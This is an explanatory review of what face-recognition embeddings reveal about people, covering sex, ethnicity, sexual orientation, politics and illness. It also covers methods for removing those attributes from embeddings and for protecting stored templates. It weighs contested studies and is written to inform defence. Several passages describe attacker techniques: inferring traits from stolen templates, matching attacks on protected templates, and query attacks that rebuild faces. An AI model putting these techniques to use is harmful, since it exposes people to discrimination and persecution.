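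Pictures from the same source can also distort results, even when they show different people. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) found that a simple classifier could tell from an embedding which photo collection the picture came from, apparently because of traces left by the camera or the conditions. If most of the women in a test came from one collection and most of the men from another, a classifier could appear to detect sex when it was actually detecting differences between the collections. The networks in that study identify people from their whole bodies, but the same error is plausible with face embeddings because they are sensitive to image quality. Training on one collection and testing on another, as Öztürk and colleagues did, is a good safeguard.

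### Does an embedding tell a thief more than a photograph?

An embedding can't contain anything about the person that the original photograph lacks. A thief who has both the photographs and the embeddings can get the same information by looking at the photographs, or by running software on them if there are millions.

Some attributes can be predicted almost as accurately from embeddings as from photographs. Li and colleagues detected smiles with 91.0% accuracy from the embeddings of a recogniser trained on the VGGFace2 dataset, compared with 92% for an earlier method that used the photographs themselves. With ArcFace embeddings, the accuracy was 81.7%. Guo and colleagues reported accuracies for sex and age group similar to those of FairFace, a program built to predict such attributes from photographs. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that FairFace is 94% accurate for sex and 60% accurate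 for age group.

Attribute leakage therefore matters mainly when a thief has only embeddings. It also matters when an operator deletes the photographs and assumes that ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive, can't be inferred from the remaining embeddings.

A thief with only embeddings could also rebuild the faces and judge these traits by eye, but a classifier is probably more reliable because rebuilt faces sometimes show the wrong age or ethnicity. The 90% balanced accuracy for ethnicity suggests that errors in ethnicity, at least, come more from the image generator than from missing information in the embedding.

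## Can embeddings reveal sexual orientation, politics or illness?

A classifier can detect visible traits, such as glasses and grey hair, from a face embedding. Several studies claim to predict traits that many people keep private, such as sexual orientation and politics, from embeddings produced by ready-made recognisers. Their classifiers did better than chance, but researchers disagree about which features of the pictures made this possible. The published accuracy figures also suggest that the predictions are more reliable than they would be in a real population.

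### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

The best-known study is *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018). It used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public profiles on a dating website. The profiles also showed whether each person was looking for men or women. VGG-Face, a public face recogniser, turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers. The researchers condensed these to 500 and trained a simple linear classifier on them.

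Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier rated the gay man as more likely to be gay 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. Guessing would give 50%, and human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women. With five pictures of each person, the classifier reached 91% for men and 83% for women. Statisticians call this pair accuracy the area under the curve, or AUC.

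Two researchers have since repeated the experiment with new photographs. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) used 20,910 dating photographs of people from many countries. *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), by Dawei Wang (not the Wang of the 2018 study), used 31,762 photographs from a US dating site. The table shows pair accuracy for one picture per person, except for Dawei Wang's figures, which average the results from all of a person's pictures.

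| Study | What the classifier received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski | VGG-Face embedding | 81% | 71% |
| Leuner | VGG-Face embedding | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner | Positions of facial landmarks | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner | Picture blurred to 25 coloured squares | 63% | 72% |
| Dawei Wang | VGG-Face embedding | 66% | 70% |

The classifier worked in both replications, but it was much less accurate for men than in the original study. In Leuner's last test, a picture of 5 by 5 squares, which shows no nose or jaw, worked about as well as the facial landmarks.

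### Face shape, grooming or the camera?

Wang and Kosinski reported that gay men's faces were on average slightly more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' slightly more masculine than straight women's. They considered this consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, offered simpler explanations. In the averaged pictures from the 2018 study they criticized, the straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow and the lesbian did not, while the gay man and the lesbian both showed traces of glasses. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found matching differences in how people said they dressed and groomed themselves. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions were enough to distinguish lesbians from straight women with a pair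 accuracy of 70%, about the same as the face classifier. They also argued that camera angle could explain the apparent differences in face shape, because a picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller.

Leuner tested some of these explanations. Pair accuracy for men was still 67% when equal shares of the gay and straight men had facial hair, and also when equal shares wore glasses, so neither feature alone can explain the result. Head angle was only weakly related to sexual orientation, but Leuner had already removed pictures with a strongly tilted or turned head, which would weaken any such relationship.

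Leuner's pictures of straight people all came from one website, while more than 90% of the downloaded pictures of gay people came from two others, one for gay men and one for gay women. Leuner acknowledges that websites may compress or process pictures differently. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to tell the websites apart, much as other classifiers can identify which photo collection an embedding came from.

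Dawei Wang's pictures all came from one site, which avoids this problem, but the results suggest even more clearly that the classifier picks up on how people present themselves. It still did better than chance when Wang covered all but a thin border of each picture, 3.3% of the area. It also beat chance with only three numbers per picture, the average brightness of red, green and blue. Gay men's pictures were brighter than straight men's, in the background as well as on the face, so the difference probably came from lighting, location or editing rather than skin. Wang concludes that dating photographs cannot show whether face shape contributes.

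Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, defend the original result on several grounds:

- The classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures, so dating photographs were not unusually revealing.
- Human judges did no better on these pictures than others had done on standardised laboratory photographs.
- The recogniser had learned to identify people across different pictures, which should make it concentrate on fixed features.
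- The outline of the face alone gave a pair accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women.

The first reply is reasonable, although people also choose their Facebook pictures. The second is weaker, because a classifier may pick up differences in brightness that human judges overlook. The third conflicts with the work of Terhörst and colleagues, who could usually tell from ArcFace embeddings whether someone wore a hat. Training a recogniser on identity therefore does not remove such features. The outline of the face is the best evidence for face shape, but it changes with the camera angle. It was also among the least useful parts of the face in Leuner's data, where the eyes were most useful.

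There is also an unresolved dispute about the original data. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman published a complaint from anonymous psychologists who had reanalysed the files Wang and Kosinski posted online. After shuffling the data and selecting people by the published procedure, they got pair accuracies below 57%. They also could not reproduce the published number of participants. The posted files contain noise added to protect participants, and according to a note in the code, results may differ minimally from the paper, but this gap is larger than that. Gelman had not checked the analysis, so it remains an allegation. The two replications don't depend on these files because they used other photographs, so they are better evidence that some signal exists. Their figures of 66% to 77% are also a safer guide to its strength than the original 81%.

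Kosinski and Wang argue that the source of the signal matters little for privacy, because even if grooming gives people away, they may not know which habits to change. That is a fair point about photographs that people choose and post themselves. The source matters more for a bank's templates, because a selfie taken to open an account lacks the lighting, background and careful selection of a dating profile photo.

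### Politics from a million profile pictures

The largest of these studies, *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021), used one picture each of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Most of the pictures came from a dating website and about 108,000 from Facebook. The VGGFace2 recogniser converted each face into 2,048 numbers.

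Kosinski's classifier picked out the conservative in 72% of pairs from the US dating site and 73% from Facebook. Comparing each face's average cosine similarity to conservatives with its average similarity to liberals worked almost as well. A thief with enough labelled faces could therefore predict political orientation with the ordinary comparison function.

Part of the signal is demographic, since older people, men and white people in the United States are more likely to be conservative. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, pair accuracy fell to 68% on the US dating site and 71% on Facebook. Head angle, facial expression, glasses and facial hair together gave only 59%. But Kosinski concedes that a wider range of changeable features, measured better, might explain the whole result. Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen pointed out in *Using deep learning to predict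 ideology from facial photographs* (2023) that no study had yet mapped which parts of the pictures political classifiers relied on.

The study compares its result with a human accuracy of 55%, but the comparison is indirect because that figure comes from earlier studies that used other photographs. The selection of participants also made the task easier than classifying everyone would be. Kosinski left out about half of the dating site's users because they had described themselves as centrist, undecided or something else other than liberal or conservative. Facebook users counted as liberal or conservative only if they answered three questions consistently.

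### Photographs without make-up, beards or smiles

In *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang tried to remove self-presentation altogether. They photographed 591 people at a private US university against a neutral background. The participants wore black T-shirts, took off jewellery and make-up, shaved if necessary, pulled back their hair and faced the camera with a neutral expression.

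This study measured politics on a scale and reported the correlation (*r*) between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect. After the researchers removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, the correlation was 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.30. The predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation in political scores (0.22² = 0.048). Under the usual conversion, a correlation of 0.22 corresponds to a pair accuracy of about 62%, compared with roughly 70% for the profile pictures.

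The paper also reports that people did about as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21. That figure came from averaging 11 raters per face, covers only the 145 faces that had enough ratings, and was the highest of 15 results. A single rater achieved only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from guessing. With 13 raters, the correlation was again 0.02, though only 59 faces had that many ratings.

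Even these photographs may not isolate face shape. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* observes that the areas the algorithm relied on, such as the eyebrows, nostrils and edge of the jaw, are the ones that change most when someone tilts their head forward. Kosinski and colleagues checked head position when they took the pictures. They also averaged each face with its mirror image, which cancels a turn to the left or right but not a tilt up or down. They accept that head position may have played some role.

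They then applied the classifier to official portraits of 3,401 politicians in three countries and got a correlation of 0.13, so the first result is unlikely to be a fluke of one student sample. But a correlation of 0.13 corresponds to a pair accuracy of only about 57%, and the correlation in Britain was only 0.08.

The standardised photographs are probably the closest comparison to templates stolen from a bank or a border gate, though none of these studies tested such templates. The thief would also need labelled pictures to train a classifier, and these would most likely come from social media, where people present themselves differently.

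### Why 80% accuracy can be wrong most of the time

Pair accuracy is measured on pairs in which one person has the trait. A thief going through a database has no such pairs, and the trait may be rare.

Suppose 5% of people have a trait, and a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. It then flags 80% of the people who have the trait and correctly clears 80% of those who don't. In a leak of 10,000 people, 500 have the trait and the classifier flags 400 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 9,500, which is 1,900 people. The share of flagged people who really have the trait, known as precision, is

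400 / (400 + 1,900) = 17.4%

The classifier is therefore wrong about 83% of the people it flags. Its overall accuracy is 80%, while answering "no" for everybody would be right 95% of the time.

This imaginary classifier is better than any of the single-picture results above. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, its 80% sensitivity and specificity correspond to a pair accuracy of 88%. The original study's pair accuracy of 81% for men corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of only about 73%. At that level, about one in eight people flagged for a trait held by 5% of the population would have it.

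Kosinski and Wang reply that an attacker can rank everyone by score and look only at the top, instead of flagging so many people. In their example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores were gay, compared with seven in a random hundred. Nine of the top ten were gay.

The arithmetic is right, and it shows that a classifier can be useful to an attacker even if it is wrong about most people who score above an ordinary cut-off. But the example uses the 91% accuracy the study reached with five pictures per person, and a stolen database often holds only one template per person. With a pair accuracy of 81%, the bell-curve model predicts about 30 gay men in the top hundred, and with Leuner's 68% it would predict even fewer.

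Rarity is less of a problem for politics, because liberals and conservatives are both large groups. But with a pair accuracy of 72%, a classifier sorting people into two equal groups would still misclassify about a third of them.

### Illness and ageing

The link between face and trait is much better established for some genetic conditions, because they alter the growth of the face. Doctors have long used the resulting facial features in diagnosis. In *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning*, Gurovich and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DeepGestalt on over 17,000 pictures of patients with more than 200 syndromes. In a test on 502 other pictures, its top ten suggestions included the correct syndrome 91% of the time.

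That test involved identifying which syndrome a patient had, which is easier than finding the few affected people in a general database. Suppose a syndrome affects one person in 10,000, and a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. In a leaked database of a million people, it would find 99 of the 100 patients and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

DeepGestalt also differs from the classifiers used for orientation and politics in that its developers trained the face recognition network itself further on patients' pictures, so that it learned to extract signs of disease. A thief who has only stored embeddings can't do this, because each picture has already been reduced to a fixed list of numbers, and later training can't recover any subtle signs the recogniser discarded. A thief with the photographs can run a medical network on them directly.

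The same distinction applies to biological age, an estimate of how much someone's body has aged compared with other people's. *FaceAge* (Bontempi et al., 2025) trained a network on photographs of 58,851 presumably healthy people aged 60 or over, then applied it to 6,196 cancer patients. On average, the patients looked about five years older than they were, and those who looked older tended to die sooner.

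This is a difference between groups, so it cannot be used to diagnose cancer from a portrait. Someone may look five years older because of smoking, sun or a bad photograph. The classifier in *FaceLinkGen* estimated age with an average error of 4.4 years, almost as large as the difference FaceAge found between cancer patients and others. An insurer that used such estimates could still charge older-looking customers more and profit on average, while being wrong about many of them.

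### Harm from a wrong guess

These guesses can harm people even when they are wrong. In the example with 10,000 people, the 1,900 who are wrongly flagged may suffer as much as the 400 who are correctly flagged. An employer who rejects applicants because software labels them gay discriminates against them whether or not the label is correct, and a score is hard to disprove. Leuner noted that at least eight countries punished homosexuality or homosexual acts with death, and argued that the mere idea of a government having such a tool is enough to frighten people.

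This is also why critics objected to publishing the 2018 study. Todorov, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, argued that talk of reading character from faces might encourage repressive governments to try it, even if it doesn't work. Kosinski and Wang answer that companies and governments were already interested in the technique, and that the people at risk deserved a warning. They used only existing tools, so in their view they gave attackers nothing new. But a warning that overstates the method's accuracy also makes it more attractive to people who would misuse it.

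The accuracy an attacker needs depends on the purpose. A political campaign choosing which advertisement to show loses almost nothing from a wrong guess, so even a weak prediction can be useful across millions of people. A blackmailer needs to be right about a particular person, and searching for that person's dating profile works better than guessing from the face. If a stolen template matches a picture on a profile, the blackmailer can read there whom the person is looking for. The remaining risk is a false match, which is far rarer than an error by these classifiers.

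## Can sensitive attributes be removed from embeddings?

A bank that uses embeddings only to check identity has no use for the sex or ethnicity they reveal. Before storing each embedding, it could apply a transformation that hides an attribute such as sex but still keeps different people apart. The recogniser stays the same, and the bank can convert its existing templates, so nobody needs to enrol again. A thief could still match the stolen templates to faces but couldn't use them to sort the victims by sex. The transformation doesn't help if the thief also gets the photographs. Researchers have published many such transformations, but a well-trained classifier can still detect the attribute after most of them, and the ones that work make recognition less accurate.

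### Why removal cannot be complete

Öztürk and colleagues argue that perfect removal is impossible. If a template determines a person's identity, and that identity determines the attribute, then the template also determines the attribute.

Let C be the attribute and R the template. The entropies H(C) and H(C | R) measure how uncertain the attribute is before and after someone sees the template. A template that always identifies the person also determines the attribute, so H(C | R) = 0. Perfect removal would require H(C | R) = H(C), which is above zero for any attribute that varies between people. No template can meet both conditions, so removing an attribute reduces recognition accuracy.

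Protection can still be useful, because the thief may not know what the template determines. A membership number identifies one member, but nobody can tell from the number alone whether that member is a woman. Similarly, if a transformation mixes men's and women's templates evenly, a thief can't learn a pattern from some people's templates and use it to infer the sex of others.

Removing sensitive attributes from templates does not protect anyone whose labelled photograph the thief has. The thief can run that photograph through the recogniser and the same transformation, find the matching template and copy the label. Any template that still works for recognition allows this. Researchers therefore test removal only on people who are not in the thief's labelled data.

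### Dropping numbers and erasing directions

The simplest methods delete part of the embedding. Incremental variable elimination (IVE), from 2019, trains a set of decision trees to predict the attribute and removes the numbers that contribute most to the prediction. Multi-IVE removes principal components, the directions in which embeddings vary most, instead of single numbers.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes INLP, a method that trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then deletes the part of each embedding that the classifier uses. If the classifier used only the third number, the customer's template (2, 1, 2) would become (2, 1, 0). INLP then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats these steps until linear classifiers predict the attribute no better than guessing.

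*LEACE* (2023) replaces this loop with a single calculation. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. The following formula makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all embeddings. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the group averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups there is only one such direction, so LEACE leaves almost all of the embedding intact.

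Groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, but any nonzero value identifies a woman. A network with hidden layers can learn such rules. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on embeddings of male- and female-associated words. A linear classifier's accuracy dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Öztürk and colleagues found that LEACE cut a linear classifier's balanced accuracy for sex on ArcFace embeddings from 65.1% to 48.0%. A network with four hidden layers scored 96.0% after the erasure, compared with 95.8% before.

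Even a linear classifier can succeed if it looks at one subgroup at a time. Suppose that three quarters of the women in a database are young and three quarters of the men are old, and that one number in their templates has these values:

| | Young | Old | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Men | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Even when the average embeddings for men and women are equal overall, a thief who knows each customer's age may still be able to infer their sex. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that no method can equalise the averages both overall and within each subgroup if the attribute is associated with a second trait and the embeddings must remain linearly informative about that trait. They found leakage within subgroups after applying LEACE in all four image networks they tested on celebrity photographs. These were general-purpose networks,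 so the size of the problem in face recognisers is unknown.

### Learning a new template

Other methods train a network to produce a new template. PFRNet (2020) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from it. PFRNet splits the code into one part for identity and one for sex. Training pushes the identity part towards the same average and spread for men and women, and the system stores only that part. Matching both goes further than matching only the averages, but the identity codes of men and women may still differ in other ways.

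*SensitiveNets* (Morales, Fierrez and colleagues, 2019) trains a transformation of face templates against an attribute classifier. One part of the training loss keeps different people's templates apart, as in FaceNet. Another part changes the templates until the classifier gives the same answer for everyone, such as a 90% probability of "male". The method then retrains the classifier on the changed templates.

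In the original test, the accuracy of predicting sex fell from 97.7% to 58.8%, while face recognition accuracy on LFW fell only from 98.4% to 95.8%. Ethnicity was harder to remove. A classifier still assigned 55.1% of people to the correct group out of three, compared with 33% for guessing.

SensitiveNets did much worse when Öztürk and colleagues retested it, and no setting brought the leakage of sex below 92%. Their attackers trained on 3.1 million pictures, compared with 9,000 in the original test. The larger training set may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also used a different recogniser and had to write their own version of SensitiveNets, as its code was not public.

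### Why the classifier used in training is a poor judge

Training optimizes a transformation only to fool the current classifier, so that classifier's failure can be misleading. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which they had estimated from dialect. The classifier used in training identified race correctly 49.0% of the time, which is about chance. They then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished network's output. It was right 56.0% of the time on the same tweets and 59.7% of the time on new ones.

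Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, explain one way this can happen. Suppose the transformation has put all the information about sex into one set of directions, A, and the classifier learns to predict sex from A. The transformation then moves the information to another set, B. When the classifier learns to use B, it forgets A, so the transformation can move the information back. The classifier keeps failing even though the embeddings never lose the information.

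PASS therefore trains against several classifiers and updates only one at a time, so the others can still detect the older directions. A new classifier identified sex with 82.06% accuracy from the original ArcFace embeddings, 73.65% after PASS, and 81.84% after a version of PASS that updated all the classifiers together. PASS was much less effective in tests by Öztürk and colleagues, where leakage stayed at 91% or more at every setting that left recognition even slightly usable.

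Öztürk and colleagues trained a variant of their own method to demonstrate a different failure. Its training classifier received a noisy copy of each template, so the transformation could lower the classifier's accuracy by shrinking the template until the noise hid the attribute. But the system stored the template without noise and scaled it back to length 1, which made the attribute readable again. The training classifier scored at most 51.8%, while a network trained afterwards scored at least 62.2%.

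### Finding the attribute by matching faces

Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, predicted sex from protected templates with the ordinary comparison function. This is possible because false matches are more common between people of the same sex, and a protected template that still works for recognition tends to keep this property.

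The attacker collects labelled photographs of other people, with equal numbers of men and women, and runs them through the recogniser and the protection method. The attacker then compares a stolen template with the resulting templates. In one version, the attacker chooses the most common sex among the 11 most similar templates. In another, the attacker averages the 10 highest similarities to men and the 10 highest to women, and chooses the sex with the higher average. The attacker must be able to run the protection method but doesn't need to know how it works.

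The attack worked best against PE-MIU, a method that cuts each embedding into blocks and shuffles them in a different order for every template. A standard classifier performs poorly on such templates because it relies on each number being in a fixed position. But the system has to realign the blocks to compare two faces, and the attacker can use the same procedure. Standard classifiers identified sex from PE-MIU templates with 50% to 71% accuracy, depending on the photo collections and the classifier. The best version of the matching attack reached 83% to 94%.

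The benefit was less clear for PFRNet. Matching reached 73% to 84%, but one standard classifier scored 86% in a test where matching reached 73%. PFRNet had therefore left a lot of information about sex in the embeddings that an attacker could extract without matching.

The attack requires similarity scores, so it fails if the templates are encrypted and the thief doesn't have the key. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) also found that encrypted embeddings did not leak sensitive attributes, whereas compressed ones did.

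### How TEMPER works

TEMPER (Öztürk et al., 2026) converts a 512-number ArcFace embedding into a shorter template, for example one of 22 numbers. It multiplies the embedding by a matrix, adds a constant to each resulting number and scales the resulting vector to length 1. Training starts with the matrix from principal component analysis, so the templates can distinguish people from the beginning.

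A separate classifier then learns to predict the attribute from the templates, and training changes the matrix to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the classifier's answer:

H = −Σ q_c log q_c

where q_c is the probability it gives to group c. An answer of 90% female and 10% male has an entropy of 0.33, while 50% each gives 0.69, the maximum for two groups.

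The easiest way to confuse the classifier would be to give everyone the same template. To prevent this, a second term in the loss penalises changes in the similarity between two pictures of the same person. If x_i and x_j are their embeddings and r_i and r_j their new templates, the penalty is the average of

(r_i · r_j − x_i · x_j)²

The penalty would be large if every template were identical, because all similarities would be 1 and two real pictures of a person are never that similar. As in PFRNet, an autoencoder also has to rebuild the embedding from both the template and a separate code for the attribute. After training, the operator keeps only the matrix and the constants.

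Leakage depends heavily on the matrix that training starts from. Starting from a random matrix, with otherwise the same training, raised leakage of sex at one setting from 51.7% to 65.8%. The similarity penalty mainly preserves recognition accuracy. In a simpler version of the method, adding it raised the true match rate (TMR) from 70.9% to 84.0%.

### Ten earlier methods under the same test

Öztürk and colleagues compared TEMPER with ten earlier methods, using four kinds of attacker that they trained after fixing each transformation:

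- a neural network with four hidden layers
- logistic regression, a linear classifier
- a nearest-neighbour vote, similar to the matching attack
- a support vector classifier, which can draw curved boundaries between groups

The attackers were trained on one photo collection and tested on different people from other collections, as in the researchers' test of unprotected embeddings. Leakage is the balanced accuracy of the best attacker.

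The table shows the highest TMR that each method kept on the IJB-C test set, at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000. A dash means that no setting reached the required leakage. Other researchers had developed FaRM for text, and DVPF limits how much information a template carries about the attribute. The row for principal components shows the result of keeping only the leading components and ignoring the attribute labels.

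| Method | Sex, leakage at most 52.5% | Sex, at most 60% | Ethnicity, at most 27.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components only | 5.1% | 82.3% | 37.3% |
| LEACE, INLP, SensitiveNets, PASS | – | – | – |
| PFRNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IVE | – | 79.3% | – |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 68.8% | 20.8% |
| DVPF | 8.2% | 32.7% | 8.1% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | – |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | – |
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 79.6% |

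Without any removal, the TMR was 97.6%, and leakage was 96.0% for sex and 90.0% for ethnicity. Leakage alone is a poor measure. PFRNet reached the strictest limit only by making everyone's templates nearly identical, so the system could no longer recognise anyone.

TEMPER is clearly the best of these methods, but hiding sex almost completely makes recognition much less accurate. The system would reject 17.6% of genuine comparisons instead of 2.4%. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the TMR falls from 96.3% to 71.0%, and the paper gives no result for an FMR of one in a million, which NIST uses. Many earlier studies would have missed most of this loss of accuracy because they reported results on LFW, an easier test on which TEMPER still scored 97.2%, compared with 99.8% without removal.

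Allowing slightly more leakage gives a much better tradeoff. With a limit of 55%, TEMPER kept a TMR of 92.1%. In a database with equal numbers of men and women, a thief would correctly guess whether someone is a man or a woman about 55 times in 100 instead of 50, which is of little use for sorting people.

Most of TEMPER's protection comes from making the template shorter. Keeping only the first 22 principal components cut the leakage of sex from 96.0% to 58.4%, and training TEMPER at the same length cut it further to 52.2%. TEMPER's main advantage is that it can keep more numbers at the same leakage, and therefore recognise people better.

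An attacker with better training data can also recover more of the removed information. Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on half of the people in each test collection and attacked the other half. One TEMPER setting with 22 numbers still kept the leakage of sex below 52.5%. But leakage of ethnicity exceeded the 27.5% limit in every setting they tested for it, and in one it rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. A thief who knows the ethnicity of some people in the stolen database would have similar training data. TEMPER also removes only one attribute at a time, so a template that hides sex may still reveal ethnicity.

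### Does removal make errors more equal?

If a recogniser relies less on sex or ethnicity, its errors might become more equal between groups. Öztürk and colleagues tested this at a common threshold with an overall FMR of one in 1,000. Before TEMPER removed information about sex, false matches were about 1.8 times as common among women as among men. With TEMPER set to limit leakage to 60%, they were 1.1 times as common. When TEMPER removed ethnicity instead, the ratio between the groups with the most and the fewest false matches fell from about 5 to 1.6.

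The FMR within each group also fell, although the overall rate stayed the same. This is probably because the recogniser now falsely matches men with women more often, so an impostor gains less from sharing the victim's sex.

With this improvement, the system rejects genuine users in every group more often. It also still rejects women more often than men. After TEMPER removed sex from the embeddings, the system rejected 7.8% of genuine comparisons for women and 4.5% for men.

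Dhar and colleagues found that PASS narrowed the gap in true match rate between men and women from 1.3 to 1.0 percentage points at a false match rate of one in 1,000, but widened it from 1.5 to 2.3 points at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

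## Can stored embeddings be made useless to a thief?

A thief can still match faces against a template that has had an attribute removed. Template protection aims to make a stolen template useless for matching too, while keeping it usable by the system it came from. The best methods achieve this unless the thief also steals a secret key. If no key protects the template, a thief can test strangers' faces against it until one matches, however the embedding was transformed.

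### Three aims

ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric data, sets three aims for a protected template:

- **Irreversible:** nobody can feasibly work out the original embedding or face from it.
- **Replaceable:** after a leak, the operator can cancel it and issue a new one for the same face.
- **Unlinkable:** someone who holds templates from two databases can't tell which ones belong to the same person.

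An ordinary embedding fails on all three counts. Template inversion can turn it back into a face, a new selfie gives nearly the same embedding, and this similarity lets an attacker link the person's records. A companion standard for testing, ISO/IEC 30136, describes a worst case in which the attacker knows every algorithm and every secret. Many methods do well only in tests that assume the attacker knows less.

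### Comparing encrypted templates

With ordinary encryption, a system must decrypt a template before each comparison. Homomorphic encryption avoids this because anyone can add two encrypted numbers, or multiply one by a known number, and get the right answer in encrypted form. These two operations are enough to compute cosine similarity.

Write E(x) for the encrypted form of x. In the three-number example, the server stores the customer's template (2, 1, 2) as E(2), E(1), E(2). When the new selfie gives (2, −1, 2), the server computes

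2 × E(2) − 1 × E(1) + 2 × E(2) = E(7)

without learning any of the stored numbers. Whoever holds the key decrypts the 7 and divides it by 9, which gives the usual similarity of 0.78.

Encryption barely slows a single login. In *CipherFace* (2025), encryption, comparison and decryption added about 38 milliseconds to a check that took 1.6 seconds in total. Searching a large gallery is harder. *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up by simplifying the templates. It replaces the 341 largest of a template's 512 numbers, in absolute value, with 1 or −1 and sets the rest to 0. The server then only adds encrypted numbers, which is much faster than multiplying them. The method simplifies the new face's template in the same way, and keeping fewer of its numbers makes the search even faster.

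| Method | Time to search a million templates | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.063 seconds | 2 GB |
| An early encrypted search (estimate) | 3.4 days | 132 GB |
| HERS | 48.9 seconds | 16.5 GB |
| IDFace, slowest setting | 0.753 seconds | 6.6 GB |
| IDFace, fastest setting | 0.126 seconds | 4.1 GB |

Accuracy fell slightly. On the IJB-C test set, the true match rate (TMR) at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000 fell from 98.39% to 98.27% at the slowest setting and to 97.78% at the fastest.

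IDFace keeps the encrypted templates on a local server and uses a separate key server that holds only the secret key. A thief who copies the local server's database gets data that looks random, and two encryptions of the same template look unrelated. This meets all three aims, but a thief who also gets the key can decrypt everything. Rahimi and colleagues point out that encryption achieves little if the computer that compares the templates also holds the key.

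IDFace doesn't encrypt the embeddings of people who are being checked, so an intruder who stays on the local server can read them as they arrive. HERS and some other methods can encrypt these embeddings too, but Kim and colleagues consider that unnecessary when the goal is to protect stored templates.

The intruder could also send made-up embeddings to the key server and learn from its answers. The yes-or-no attack described earlier recovers a template from roughly 11,000 answers. Rahimi and colleagues rebuilt faces from such templates, and the attacked system accepted them more than 98% of the time. At IDFace's fastest speed, 11,000 searches take about 23 minutes. IDFace's coarse rounding of each new face might weaken the attack, but limiting how many queries the key server answers would be a more dependable defence.

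### A personal key for each template

Other methods scramble each person's template with a key unique to that person. The system scrambles the new embedding with the same key and compares the two scrambled versions without unscrambling them. The key can be kept on the user's phone or a card, or the operator can keep it in a separate store.

PolyProtect, which Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021), in *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios*, proposed, turns several numbers of the embedding into one. The key consists of whole-number coefficients and exponents. Suppose a customer's coefficients are 3, −2 and 1, and the exponents are 2, 1 and 3. The template (2, 1, 2) becomes

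3 × 2² − 2 × 1¹ + 1 × 2³ = 18

The new selfie gives 22, which is fairly close to 18. A thief who steals the 18 and the key still can't be sure of the template, because (0, −9, 0) and countless other lists also give 18.

The real method combines five numbers at a time. Consecutive groups can share up to four numbers, and this overlap determines how much of the embedding's information the template keeps. The table shows results for FaceNet embeddings of 128 numbers, which had a TMR of 99.62% without protection. The TMR column assumes that the keys are secret. The last two columns show how often a thief with the template and the key could compute an embedding that passed as the victim's in an unprotected system.

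| Overlap | Numbers in the template | TMR at FMR 1 in 1,000 | Inversion success at FMR 1 in 1,000 | Inversion success at FMR 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 96.70% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32 | 98.88% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 42 | 99.59% | 1% | 8% |
| 3 | 63 | 99.78% | 15% | 52% |
| 4 | 124 | 99.87% | 95% | 95% |

With an overlap of 3 or 4, the system recognised people slightly better than it did without protection, because impostors had the wrong key as well as the wrong face. This advantage disappears if the key leaks. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel recommend an overlap of 2 for most uses and advise against 4.

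Replacing a leaked template carries a risk, because each version gives the thief more equations about the same face. With an overlap of 2, a thief who had nine or ten versions and their keys could recover about 90% of the embeddings. The test assumed that every version came from the same photograph, but a real customer would take a new selfie each time.

PolyProtect is also not perfectly unlinkable. On a scale from 0 (unlinkable) to 1, its templates scored between 0.09 and 0.16, while unprotected embeddings scored close to 1. But these are averages, and some pairs of templates had such extreme similarity scores that they almost certainly belonged to the same person. Choosing the keys more carefully can avoid some of these cases.

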